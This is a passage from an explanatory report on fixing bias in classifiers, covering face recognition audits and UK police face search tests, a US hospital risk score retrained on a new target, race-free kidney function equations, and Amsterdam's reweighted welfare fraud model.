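The pattern fits the spot-fix hypothesis, but other explanations are possible because there is no baseline for age. If Microsoft's age gap was 40 points before its update, the fix generalised to some extent. If it was 29 points, the fix did nothing for age, and if it was 20, the update widened the gap.

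Accuracy on this harder task was 74% for Microsoft, 58% for Amazon and 55% for Clarifai, even though the auditors accepted any estimate within eight years. Some of the error may come from the labels, because the auditors calculated each celebrity's age from the photograph's upload date. An old picture uploaded years later is therefore labelled with the wrong age.

Clarifai's smaller age gap is weak evidence that the audited companies neglected age while improving gender classification, because Clarifai was much less accurate overall. Calculated from subgroups of equal size, Microsoft's accuracy on age was roughly 83% for pictures of lighter-skinned people and 65% for pictures of darker-skinned people. The figures for Clarifai are about 56% and 55%, so Microsoft's product was more accurate for darker-skinned people than Clarifai's was for either group. A small gap between groups does not show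 that a product is useful, since a product that does little better than guessing will also have a small gap.

All three products did worst on lighter-skinned men when detecting smiles. If a shortage of darker-skinned women in the training photographs had caused all the gaps, the products should have done worst on those women in every task. The gaps seem to have partly separate causes, which gives an innocent explanation for narrow fixes. A company can improve its gender classifier by adding thousands of photographs of darker-skinned women labeled "female", but these won't improve its age estimator unless someone also records the women's ages.

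Even within one task, an error rate can miss a bias. A product that names celebrities can only name those on its list. White people made up 74% of Clarifai's list and 37% of Microsoft's estimated list, but no test on 80 very famous faces could reveal this difference. The audits also did not cover every group that face analysis treats badly. Raji and colleagues mention transgender Uber drivers who were locked out of their accounts by a face check. Auditors who look only at skin colour and binary gender will not find such cases, though programs that search automatically for poorly served subgroups might.

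### From classifying faces to matching them

Police forces and border agencies mostly use face software to decide whether two pictures show the same person, a different task from guessing someone's sex. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a demographic study of 189 algorithms, which covered most of the industry. Privacy SOS, a campaign group's website, describes it as the first study to examine bias in identification, where software searches for one face among many. In one-to-one matching, which is used to unlock phones, false positive rates for Asian and African American faces were 10 to 100 times as high as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. African American women often had the highest rates.

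Raji and Buolamwini later cited these results as a sign that progress on one task does not necessarily carry over to another. The results are weak evidence about fixes, because NIST measured the whole industry only once. They cannot show whether the companies that had repaired their gender classifiers also got better at matching. According to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of ‘bias’ in facial biometrics*, NIST advised caution about drawing conclusions from Buolamwini's studies. NIST's study does establish that large racial gaps in matching were common almost two years after *Gender Shades*. The wide spread between algorithms also suggests that much depends on how a company builds its product.

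Sellers of the technology put more weight on the checks made after the software gives its answer. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that differences between groups are not affecting high-risk uses in the United States, partly because a human analyst checks the results. British police also rely on human checks, and recent tests and inspections in Britain have examined both the software and the people who use it.

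### Face search by British police

Police in the United Kingdom run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, such as a doorbell camera image, and software from Cognitec compares it with about 19 million photographs taken in custody. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and can hide candidates who score below a threshold.

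The government commissioned an independent test, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, and published it in December 2025. Testers searched for 401 volunteers in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs. The volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. Testers ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. The false positive rate here is the share of searches for people not in the database that still returned somebody.

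| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | False positives, white women | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate for Black men was 0.4%. A test that compared only Black people with white people would have found rates of 5.5% and 0.04%, and missed that almost all the errors concerned women. The Home Office says that at the setting police used, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, it reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where false positives were common and unequal across groups.

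Each group's share of the wrong matches also depends on who is searched for. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong matches. If the people searched for had resembled those whom police arrest, the share would have been 9%. The laboratory concluded that the choice of whom to search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias. Even at 9%, Black women would appear far too often, since they account for only about 1% of the arrests in that calculation. The actual share would differ because the test database, unlike a real one, held equal numbers of each group.

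#### Raising the threshold

Police chiefs had already tried the quickest fix, which was to raise the match threshold. The National Police Chiefs' Council withdrew the higher threshold a month after ordering it, according to the online magazine DESIblitz. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces had successfully argued for the reversal because the higher threshold produced fewer potential suspects. The share of searches that returned a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. The council's own documents said that the higher threshold greatly reduced the effect of the bias.

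Raising the threshold also covers cases nobody reported, as it did with Google's label "gun". At a threshold of 0.9, the laboratory found no false positives. The inequality moved to false negatives, as the software found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers, 91.3% of the white ones and 86.9% of the Black ones.

In the laboratory, moving from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced the share of people found by only seven points, while the forces lost three quarters of their possible matches. Street footage is worse than the volunteers' photographs, so correct matches probably score lower in practice. Many of the lost candidates may also have been the wrong people, whom the change was meant to remove. The police would have had to check how many of the lost matches were correct to know how much each explanation contributed to the fall from 56% to 14%.

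#### Replacing the software

A newer version of the same product might also have helped. Police were using version 5.5 when version 5.9 was current, and a Cognitec manager told the trade publication Biometric Update that upgrades since 5.5 had greatly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). If the company's claim is right, a working fix existed but did not reach the people in the police database because nobody had installed it.

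The Home Office instead bought an algorithm from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same photographs of the same volunteers. At any threshold between 3052 and 3981 on Idemia's own scale, the software found everyone who was in the database and never returned a wrong person.

A product that makes no mistakes can't show a gap, so looser settings are more informative. At a threshold that gave the new algorithm an overall false positive rate of 2.0%, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women. The old software, at a similar overall rate of 2.7%, had rates of 9.9% and 0.1%. The new algorithm is fairer as well as more accurate, at least on these faces. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, but with 60 Black women among the volunteers, the test could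 easily miss a modest difference.

The perfect score should be treated with caution because the laboratory found the range from 3052 to 3981 from the scores in these same searches. The highest score for a wrong match was 3051, and the lowest for a correct match was 3981. Other photographs would give different limits. The volunteers' pictures were sharp and mostly well posed, and the laboratory warns that a change in image quality may require a different threshold. The real database is also about a hundred times as large as the test database, so each search includes many more strangers who might look similar.

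#### What happened in 2026

The Home Office planned to test the new algorithm in operation early in 2026. Meanwhile, the National Physical Laboratory (2026) reused the 2022 photographs to test a different product, Corsight's live recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reports no significant differences between groups at two of the three thresholds examined. The data protection regulator's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (ICO, 2026) notes that Essex Police had earlier paused its live recognition over possible problems with accuracy and bias. Using one set of photographs for every product makes the comparisons fair, but it also means that several decisions about police software now rest on the same 401 faces.

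The Home Office and the police relied on people to catch the old software's mistakes. A trained operator and then an investigator must look at each match, and the police reissued their guidance to remind them. The APCC, which represents elected police commissioners, said there was no evidence that the bias had harmed anyone in a particular case, but attributed this to luck more than design. Ministers had known of the bias since October 2024, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, and asked the police inspectorate to find out whether it had affected people.

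In November 2026, the inspectors reported that they still found the algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises coverage in the Guardian. If forces were still searching with the Cognitec software, this finding is not evidence about its replacement. The inspectors' other criticism, which would apply to either product, was that some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead and not evidence, and that in a small number of cases officers had relied on matches too heavily.

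## Health risk scores rebuilt on a different target

IBM and Microsoft could improve their gender classifiers with more varied photographs because the labels on those photographs were mostly right. By contrast, the maker of a risk score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care had plenty of data on Black patients but had trained the score to predict the wrong thing. Researchers traced the score's bias to that choice, changed the target and measured the bias again. This case gives the strongest evidence that a fix can remove a cause of bias.

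### Who gets extra care

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with several serious illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial risk scores to rank patients. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, obtained one widely used score for patients at a large academic hospital, along with their insurance claims and medical records. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients, using data from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of the score for its programme and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

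At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

To see how much this affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill in both groups. This raised the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

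### Why an accurate forecast of cost understates need

The score used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs, to predict what a patient's care would cost the following year. It did not use race. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, for instance, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

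But the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were equally ill. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest other causes, such as poor transport, jobs that leave no time for appointments, distrust of doctors and prejudice among doctors. A smaller share of the spending on Black patients went to specialists and surgery, and a larger share went to emergency visits and dialysis. Overall, Black patients had 58% more active conditions than white patients but cost only 12% more.

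The researchers define a score as unbiased if Black and white people with the same score have the same average outcome. In symbols, E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white], where E is the average, Y is the outcome that matters and R is the score. The equation roughly held when Y was cost but failed when Y was illness. It can't hold for both if the health system spends different amounts on equally ill Black and white people.

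Suppose a hypothetical health system spends $2,000 a year per condition on white patients and $1,600 on Black patients. A perfect forecast of annual spending would be $8,000 for a white patient with four conditions and $6,400 for a Black patient with four. If the programme accepts everyone with a forecast of at least $8,000, it accepts the white patient and rejects the Black patient, who would need a fifth condition to qualify.

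A routine accuracy check would not have exposed the problem either. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) observes that cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a reliable, well-measured stand-in.

### The same data with three targets

To test whether the target was the cause, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models using the same patients, the same training procedure and the same inputs, again without race. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the year. The researchers trained the models on two thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

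| What the model predicted | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of avoidable costs | Group's share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The new model was also better at finding sick people. The patients it chose accounted for 14.8% of all active conditions, against 10.5% for those chosen by the cost model (last column). This is better evidence that the new model was fairer, because a developer could get the same increase in the Black share by adding points for being Black.

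The row for avoidable costs gives a little evidence that the benefit generalises. The model trained on avoidable costs found more chronic conditions than the one trained on total costs, although neither was trained to predict them. At least within this hospital, then, a target somewhat closer to need also improved results on a separate measure of need.

The group selected by the conditions model accounted for 12.1% of total costs, compared with 16.5% under the old target, which may be a drawback for an insurer that runs the programme to save money.

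The hospital's doctors could correct for the original score because they had a say in who joined the programme, but they made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from a random pick among people with similar scores. Giving the same number of places to the patients with the most predicted conditions would have raised the share to 29.2%. This result suggests that human checks, which British police also relied on to catch their software's mistakes, can leave most of a bias in place.

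### An 84% reduction on national data

The researchers then contacted the maker, which Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) identified as Optum. The company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

The company and the researchers then kept the inputs and the training process but changed the prediction target from future cost to an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

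The fix treated Black patients like everyone else, without adding examples of them, giving their records extra weight or setting a separate threshold for them. The gap shrank because the new target depended less on how much the health system had spent on each person. If that is the reason, the fix should also help other people who get less care than they need. In his written testimony to a US Senate committee, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) names poorer, rural and less-educated patients as examples. The shared-cause hypothesis predicts that scores for these unflagged cases would improve too.

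The 2019 study did not test that prediction. The 84% describes the gap between Black and white patients, which was the flagged case. The researchers reported no such figure for other ethnic groups and did not divide the result by race and sex. They also couldn't study intersections of race and ethnicity because of how they had grouped the patients. The national data covered only people with commercial insurance, whereas 29% of the hospital sample had Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people. The study used only past records, so it can't show whom a hospital using the new index would have enrolled, or whether those patients would have become healthier.

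Another weakness is that the researchers judged the new index by counting chronic conditions, a measure of health, when health was also one of the two things the index predicted. They had compared the original score with blood tests and blood pressure, but published no such comparison for the new index.

A diagnosis is itself a proxy for illness. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for hospitals and insurers, that people must see a doctor before anyone can record their illness. Suppose doctors have recorded 90% of city patients' conditions but only 60% of rural patients' conditions. City patients with an average of 3.6 recorded conditions would have an average of 4 real ones, while rural patients with the same recorded average would have 6. A score trained on recorded conditions would treat the two groups as equally ill, and an audit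 that used the same records would find no bias. The new target may therefore have worked well for insured Black patients, whose illnesses were often on record even when treatment was lacking, but might do less for people who rarely see a doctor.

The guide describes an organisation that wanted to find people with poorly controlled diabetes, but many of its patients had never had the relevant blood test. It trained a model only on people who had taken the test, used the model to predict results for everyone else, and planned to send home testing kits to those at highest risk. In early results, the model disproportionately picked out patients of colour and residents of poorer neighbourhoods. The kits would then supply labels missing from the old records.

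*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets With Subgroup Learnability* (2025) compares the same three targets using AEq, a measure of how a model learns from the data of different groups. When the target was chronic conditions, the difference between Black and white patients disappeared among those at high risk. Among patients at lower risk, significant differences remained for every target. Changing the target might therefore be less effective further down the ranking, where the hospital in the 2019 study left the choice to doctors.

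### What the maker and its customers did next

Optum thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", according to Nature. The company argued that hospitals were meant to combine the cost model with other information, especially doctors' expertise. The enrolment figures weaken that defence, at least for the hospital in the study.

Regulators reacted within a day or two of publication. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* reports that on 25 October 2019, two New York officials told UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, to show that the product, Impact Pro, did not discriminate or to stop using it. Customers said less, and Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* notes that eight of the largest health insurers and two major hospitals declined to comment.

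The researchers had hoped the company would include the improvements in a future version. Optum does not appear to have announced that it did, so the 84% remains a research result. In February 2024 Obermeyer told the senators that "many of the biased algorithms we studied remain in use today", but did not say whether Optum's was among them. He added that many developers still advertised models that predict costs as predictors of "health risks" or "health needs". Several insurers had worked with his team by 2021, including Blue Cross Blue Shield of North Carolina and Harvard Pilgrim Health Care. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote in their guide that retrained models were "far more fair", but gave no figures for individual companies.

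Some users can't change the target because they have no data on health. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, tested whether removing inputs could help such users. They compared two models that predicted cost, using an artificial dataset that Obermeyer's team had released to imitate the hospital's records. One model used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details such as race. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients.

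Fewer inputs can help here because past spending partly measures access to care. If two people are equally ill, the one who cost more last year will probably cost more next year too, but doesn't necessarily need more help. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions, a developer should leave out an input if, after accounting for the other inputs, it is positively related to the proxy and negatively related to the true outcome, or the reverse. But a developer who has only the proxy can't check how an input relates to the true outcome and has to rely on assumptions.

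### Other medical scores with the wrong target

Obermeyer and colleagues list several bad labels in medicine besides cost. Most American emergency departments decide who sees a doctor first using an index that partly reflects how many resources a patient is likely to use. At one large medical centre, the team found that the index caught critical conditions much more reliably in white patients than in Black patients. Clinics also use models that predict who will miss an appointment, and these don't distinguish patients who had no transport from those who chose not to come. Prisons and welfare offices also use risk scores that substitute a record for the thing it is supposed to measure.

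A correction to a risk score's target may not carry over to the next model, as happened with heart disease scores. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, recount that the early Framingham score predicted only coronary heart disease. It did so reasonably well for Black patients but missed heart failure, which is more common among them. Researchers then built a broader score that included heart failure. Another team later chose its own target for the pooled cohort equations, the next widely used model, which predicted other heart problems better for Black patients but left out heart failure again. The American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations restored it.

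PREVENT also makes it harder to say what counts as an improvement. According to an analysis that Coots and colleagues cite, switching to it would make about 17 million fewer American adults eligible for certain heart drugs, and a larger proportion of Black than white adults would lose eligibility. Coots and colleagues think this may still be right, because the previous equations overestimated risk for every racial group.

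### Removing race from the kidney equation

Doctors made a different kind of fix to the equation that estimates kidney function. The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is how much blood the kidneys filter per minute. Measuring it directly is slow and costly, so laboratories usually estimate it from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The equation works as a classifier because doctors apply cut-offs to the result to diagnose kidney disease and decide who can join the transplant waiting list.

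Black people have higher creatinine levels on average than other people. The American equations allowed for this by giving Black patients a higher GFR estimate than other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex. Critics said this treated race as biology and made Black patients look healthier than they were, which could delay treatment. They were disputing the use of race as an input. The target, unlike the hospital score's, was sound, because the developers had fitted the equations to direct measurements of GFR.

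Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, fitted a new equation that left race out. They built it on 10 studies with 8,254 participants and tested it on 12 others with 4,050 participants, 14.3% of whom were Black. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Difference between the groups |
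|---|---|---|---|
| Old equation, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| Old equation, race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| New equation, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.5 |

The new equation reversed the direction of the error for Black participants but barely changed its size, and it created a larger error for everyone else. Obermeyer and colleagues tested the hospital score by whether the same score meant the same need in both groups. By that test, the fix more than doubled the gap. A single formula that uses only creatinine, age and sex can't fit both groups because their creatinine levels differ, so its estimates are too low for one and too high for the other.

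The new equation may still be preferable if overestimates, which can delay a transplant, do more harm than underestimates, which can lead to unnecessary diagnosis and treatment. Coots and colleagues argue that doctors and policymakers should make this choice openly. If they want Black patients to get more transplants, they can give those patients priority directly instead of using an estimate that makes them look sicker than they are.

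Adding a new measurement helps more than removing an old one. Cystatin C is a blood protein whose level is much less closely related to race than creatinine's. Inker and colleagues found that a race-free equation using both substances was more accurate and had a smaller gap between groups than one using either alone. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of earlier studies. On average, equations based on cystatin C alone gave estimates that were 0.5 too high for Black participants and 0.1 too low for others. Creatinine equations gave estimates that were too low by 2.1 for Black participants and 1.3 for others. These averages pool equations with and without race, so much larger errors are not visible in them. Individual results for Black participants ranged from 9.0 too high to 12.3 too low.

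The pattern also appears in England. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* (2026) followed people there with moderate kidney disease. The new creatinine equation was less accurate for Black people than for white people, while equations that included cystatin C showed no clear difference. But removing the adjustment for Black patients from the older equations did not significantly reduce their accuracy for Black people. Researchers had derived that adjustment mainly from American patients, and it apparently did little for Black patients in England.

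Unlike the hospital score's new index, this fix came with a push for adoption. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended that every laboratory in the country adopt the new creatinine equation immediately. Much of the evidence about how the equation affects care is projected. Inker and colleagues projected that it would increase the number of Black adults classified as having kidney disease. The total among all adults would fall from 29.6 million to 26.9 million, according to *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*, because the equation raises estimated kidney function for everyone who is not Black.

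PracticeUpdate, a news service for doctors, reports a projection that deleting the race term from the old equation would make 14,000 more Black patients eligible for transplants and 60,000 more eligible to see a specialist. Switching to the new equation would probably benefit fewer, because the median errors suggest that it lowers Black patients' estimates by about 7 points, compared with about 11 for deleting the term.

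Some hospitals had deleted the race term on their own before 2021. Coots and colleagues report that this slightly increased diagnoses of kidney disease among Black adults, and they warn that some of those diagnoses may have been wrong. Becoming eligible for a transplant also doesn't guarantee receiving one. The average wait for a kidney from a deceased donor was five years in 2021, and more than half of the people on the list could expect to die or be removed from it before receiving a kidney.

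## Fixed models tested on new people

The researchers who rebuilt the hospital risk score could test it only on past records, but Amsterdam ran a changed model on people who were applying for welfare. The model was a classifier that screened applications, and the city changed it after its own tests showed a bias.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, which was meant to replace the caseworkers' first reading and flag fewer people, more accurately. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the project's history, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying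 to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the technical findings. Lighthouse, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model, but privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' data, so Lighthouse designed tests for the city to run on that data.

The model calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, and the city flagged any application that scored above 0.56. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, groups the inputs under home address, housing situation, earlier benefits, assets and income. One input was the number of addresses the city had on file for the applicant. The city left out sex and nationality, dropped age after an advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates objected, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

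The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had judged more than half of these cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The model was therefore trained on a group quite unlike the applicants it would be used on. The city also admitted that the training labels depended on subjective judgement.

Before the model went live, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

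### Four measures of one model

The city judged fairness by the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group, including those who did deserve an investigation. An investigation burdens people who have done nothing wrong, and the city wanted that burden to fall equally on each group. Lighthouse Reports calculated this share and three other measures for the first model.

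| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rightly or wrongly | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three rows look worse for non-Dutch applicants. The last looks worse for Dutch applicants, because the model was more likely to be wrong when it flagged a Dutch person than when it flagged a non-Dutch person.

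The second and third rows show why. Wrongly flagged people made up 13.70% of all Dutch applicants and 25.86% of the Dutch applicants who did not merit an investigation. So 13.70/25.86, or 53%, of Dutch applicants did not merit one, and 47% did. That 47% is the base rate for Dutch applicants, and the same calculation gives a base rate of 60% for non-Dutch applicants. The table also implies that the model's detection rate, the share of people it should have flagged that it did flag, was 44% for Dutch applicants and 59% for non-Dutch applicants.

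An identity links the four quantities. If p is the base rate, D the detection rate, FPR the false positive rate and FDR the false discovery rate, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × D.

The formula follows from counting flags. As a share of the whole group, right flags are p × D and wrong flags are (1 − p) × FPR. The ratio of wrong flags to right ones is FDR/(1 − FDR). For Dutch applicants, the formula gives 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44, or about 0.26. For the others, it gives 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59, or about 0.44.

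If the city had given both groups the same false discovery rate and the same detection rate, the last two factors would be equal, but the first would still be 0.89 for one group and 1.48 for the other, so the false positive rates would have to differ. According to the impossibility result, when base rates differ, a classifier that flags some people correctly and some wrongly cannot have equal false positive rates, false discovery rates and detection rates in both groups, though it can match two of the three. The result doesn't apply to a classifier that never flags anyone wrongly.

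The mathematics rules out perfect equality on all the measures at once, but all the gaps can still shrink together. It therefore doesn't support the stronger claim by Lighthouse Reports that reducing bias on one definition will "always result in increased bias according to another definition". A better model, perhaps with more informative inputs, might catch 90% of the people it should in both groups and have a false positive rate of 10% in both. With base rates of 47% and 60%, its false discovery rates would be about 11% and 7%, a gap of 4 points compared with the first model's 6. The gaps in the other two rows of the table would also shrink, from 18 points to 10 for all flags and from 4 points to just over 1 for wrong flags.

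Equal results on the city's chosen measure could still leave honest non-Dutch applicants at greater risk of being flagged. If the model had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each whole group, the false positive rate would have been 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch ones, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had done nothing wrong. The base rates also depend on investigators' judgements. If investigators were too ready to find fault with migrants' paperwork, the true rates were closer together than 47% and 60%, and some of the non-Dutch applicants counted as rightly flagged had done nothing wrong.

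### Reweighting by nationality

The city reweighted the training data. Among cases that merited an investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among cases that didn't merit an investigation. Under the standard formula, used in the earlier example of job applicants, nationality no longer predicts the outcome in the weighted data.

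On the test data, the fix did what the city wanted. The model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and about the same share of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, however, grew substantially, and the table helps explain why. A model that flags fewer non-Dutch people will mostly stop flagging the doubtful cases, so it will be right more often about those it still flags, and it was already right more often about the non-Dutch people it flagged. Reweighting adds no new information, so the city could not expect the all-round improvement of the imaginary model above.

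Men did no better after the fix for nationality than before it. The city knew about their disadvantage but had not tried to correct it.

The first model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for other applicants, and reweighting widened the difference. A city spokesperson later said that the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Parents were therefore an unflagged case, and the fix harmed them without anyone at the city noticing. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting might help migrants overall and still leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

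Simulations by Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, help to explain such side effects. They generated artificial patients in two groups with different rates of a disease, trained six types of classifier with and without the standard weights, and repeated this 3,000 times. Reweighting pulls each group's predicted risk towards the population average. A small group affects that average least and usually lies furthest from it, so its predictions move most. When the group with more disease made up 20% of the population, a logistic regression missed 30.7% of its cases before reweighting and 36.8% after. The difference in missed cases between the groups shrank, but about three quarters of that reduction came from the smaller group's results getting worse. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have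 noticed these changes.

Missing a disease harms the patient, but a welfare applicant whose error is missed avoids an investigation. In Amsterdam, reweighting would therefore harm Dutch applicants, the group with the lower base rate, by flagging more of them.

The simulated classifiers had each patient's group as an input. Smart Check did not have nationality as an input, so reweighting had to act through inputs related to it. Ionescu and colleagues caution that the effect may differ in that situation. In an invented example, migrants have more past addresses than other applicants, and parents are more likely to have received benefits before. If reweighting makes the model rely less on addresses, the model may then rely more on earlier benefits, which would put parents at a disadvantage.

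### The live pilot

Before the pilot, the city said in the Algorithm Register that its model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics. In the pilot, it ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August 2023, but the city's pages list an April start.

The bias had reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was hardly better at picking the right ones. In November 2023 the alderman in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project. The city went back to its caseworkers, whom it had found in its own analysis to be biased against the same two groups.

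The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a milder account, in which the model appeared to outperform the old method, false positives fell, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts cannot both be right about false positives. They are easier to reconcile on bias, because 1,600 applications are not many. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10.0% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The relative difference is 22%, but the gap of 2.2 points has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it could be chance. If the rates were 30.0% and 36.6%, the relative difference would be the same, but the gap of 6.6 points would be well outside its margin of under 5. We can't tell from the relative figure alone which situation the city was in.

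There is some reason for caution about all these numbers, because the city ran the tests itself and could not fully reproduce its earlier results when it repeated parts of the analysis. Lighthouse Reports found no sign that anyone had adjusted the figures, which largely matched the city's internal reports.

### The fix or the applicants?

If the reversal was real, the fix may have overcorrected, or the 2023 applicants may have differed from those in the earlier data in ways that would have changed any model's errors.

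Reweighting can overcorrect because the weights depend on the difference in base rates in the training data, whether or not the model treats the groups unequally. One of the simulated classifiers, a decision tree, missed almost the same share of cases in both groups before reweighting. Afterwards, the share it missed was 4.3 points higher in the group with more disease. A model that was biased when tested could also be overcorrected if, without reweighting, it would not have shown that bias among later applicants.

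The results for men and women suggest that the gap by nationality reversed in the pilot because of the applicants, or at least because of something other than the weights. The city did not reweight by sex, and reweighting barely changed men's disadvantage on the test data, yet that gap also reversed in the pilot. Whatever reversed it could also have reversed the gap by nationality.

The threshold probably contributed. More than half the training cases merited investigation, so a cut-off of 0.56 that suited those cases was likely too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks this explains the excess flags. A low cut-off also flags people with middling scores, who may be a different mix of men, women and nationalities from people with high scores. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of wrong flags, but the published results don't show whether it would have restored the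 balance between groups.

The results may also depend on how investigators decide that a flag was wrong. If they find fault with migrants' applications more readily, migrants will seem to be wrongly flagged less often, whoever does the flagging. That would fit both the pilot and the caseworkers' record. It can't be the full explanation, because experts also judged the flags in the earlier test, where migrants fared worse.

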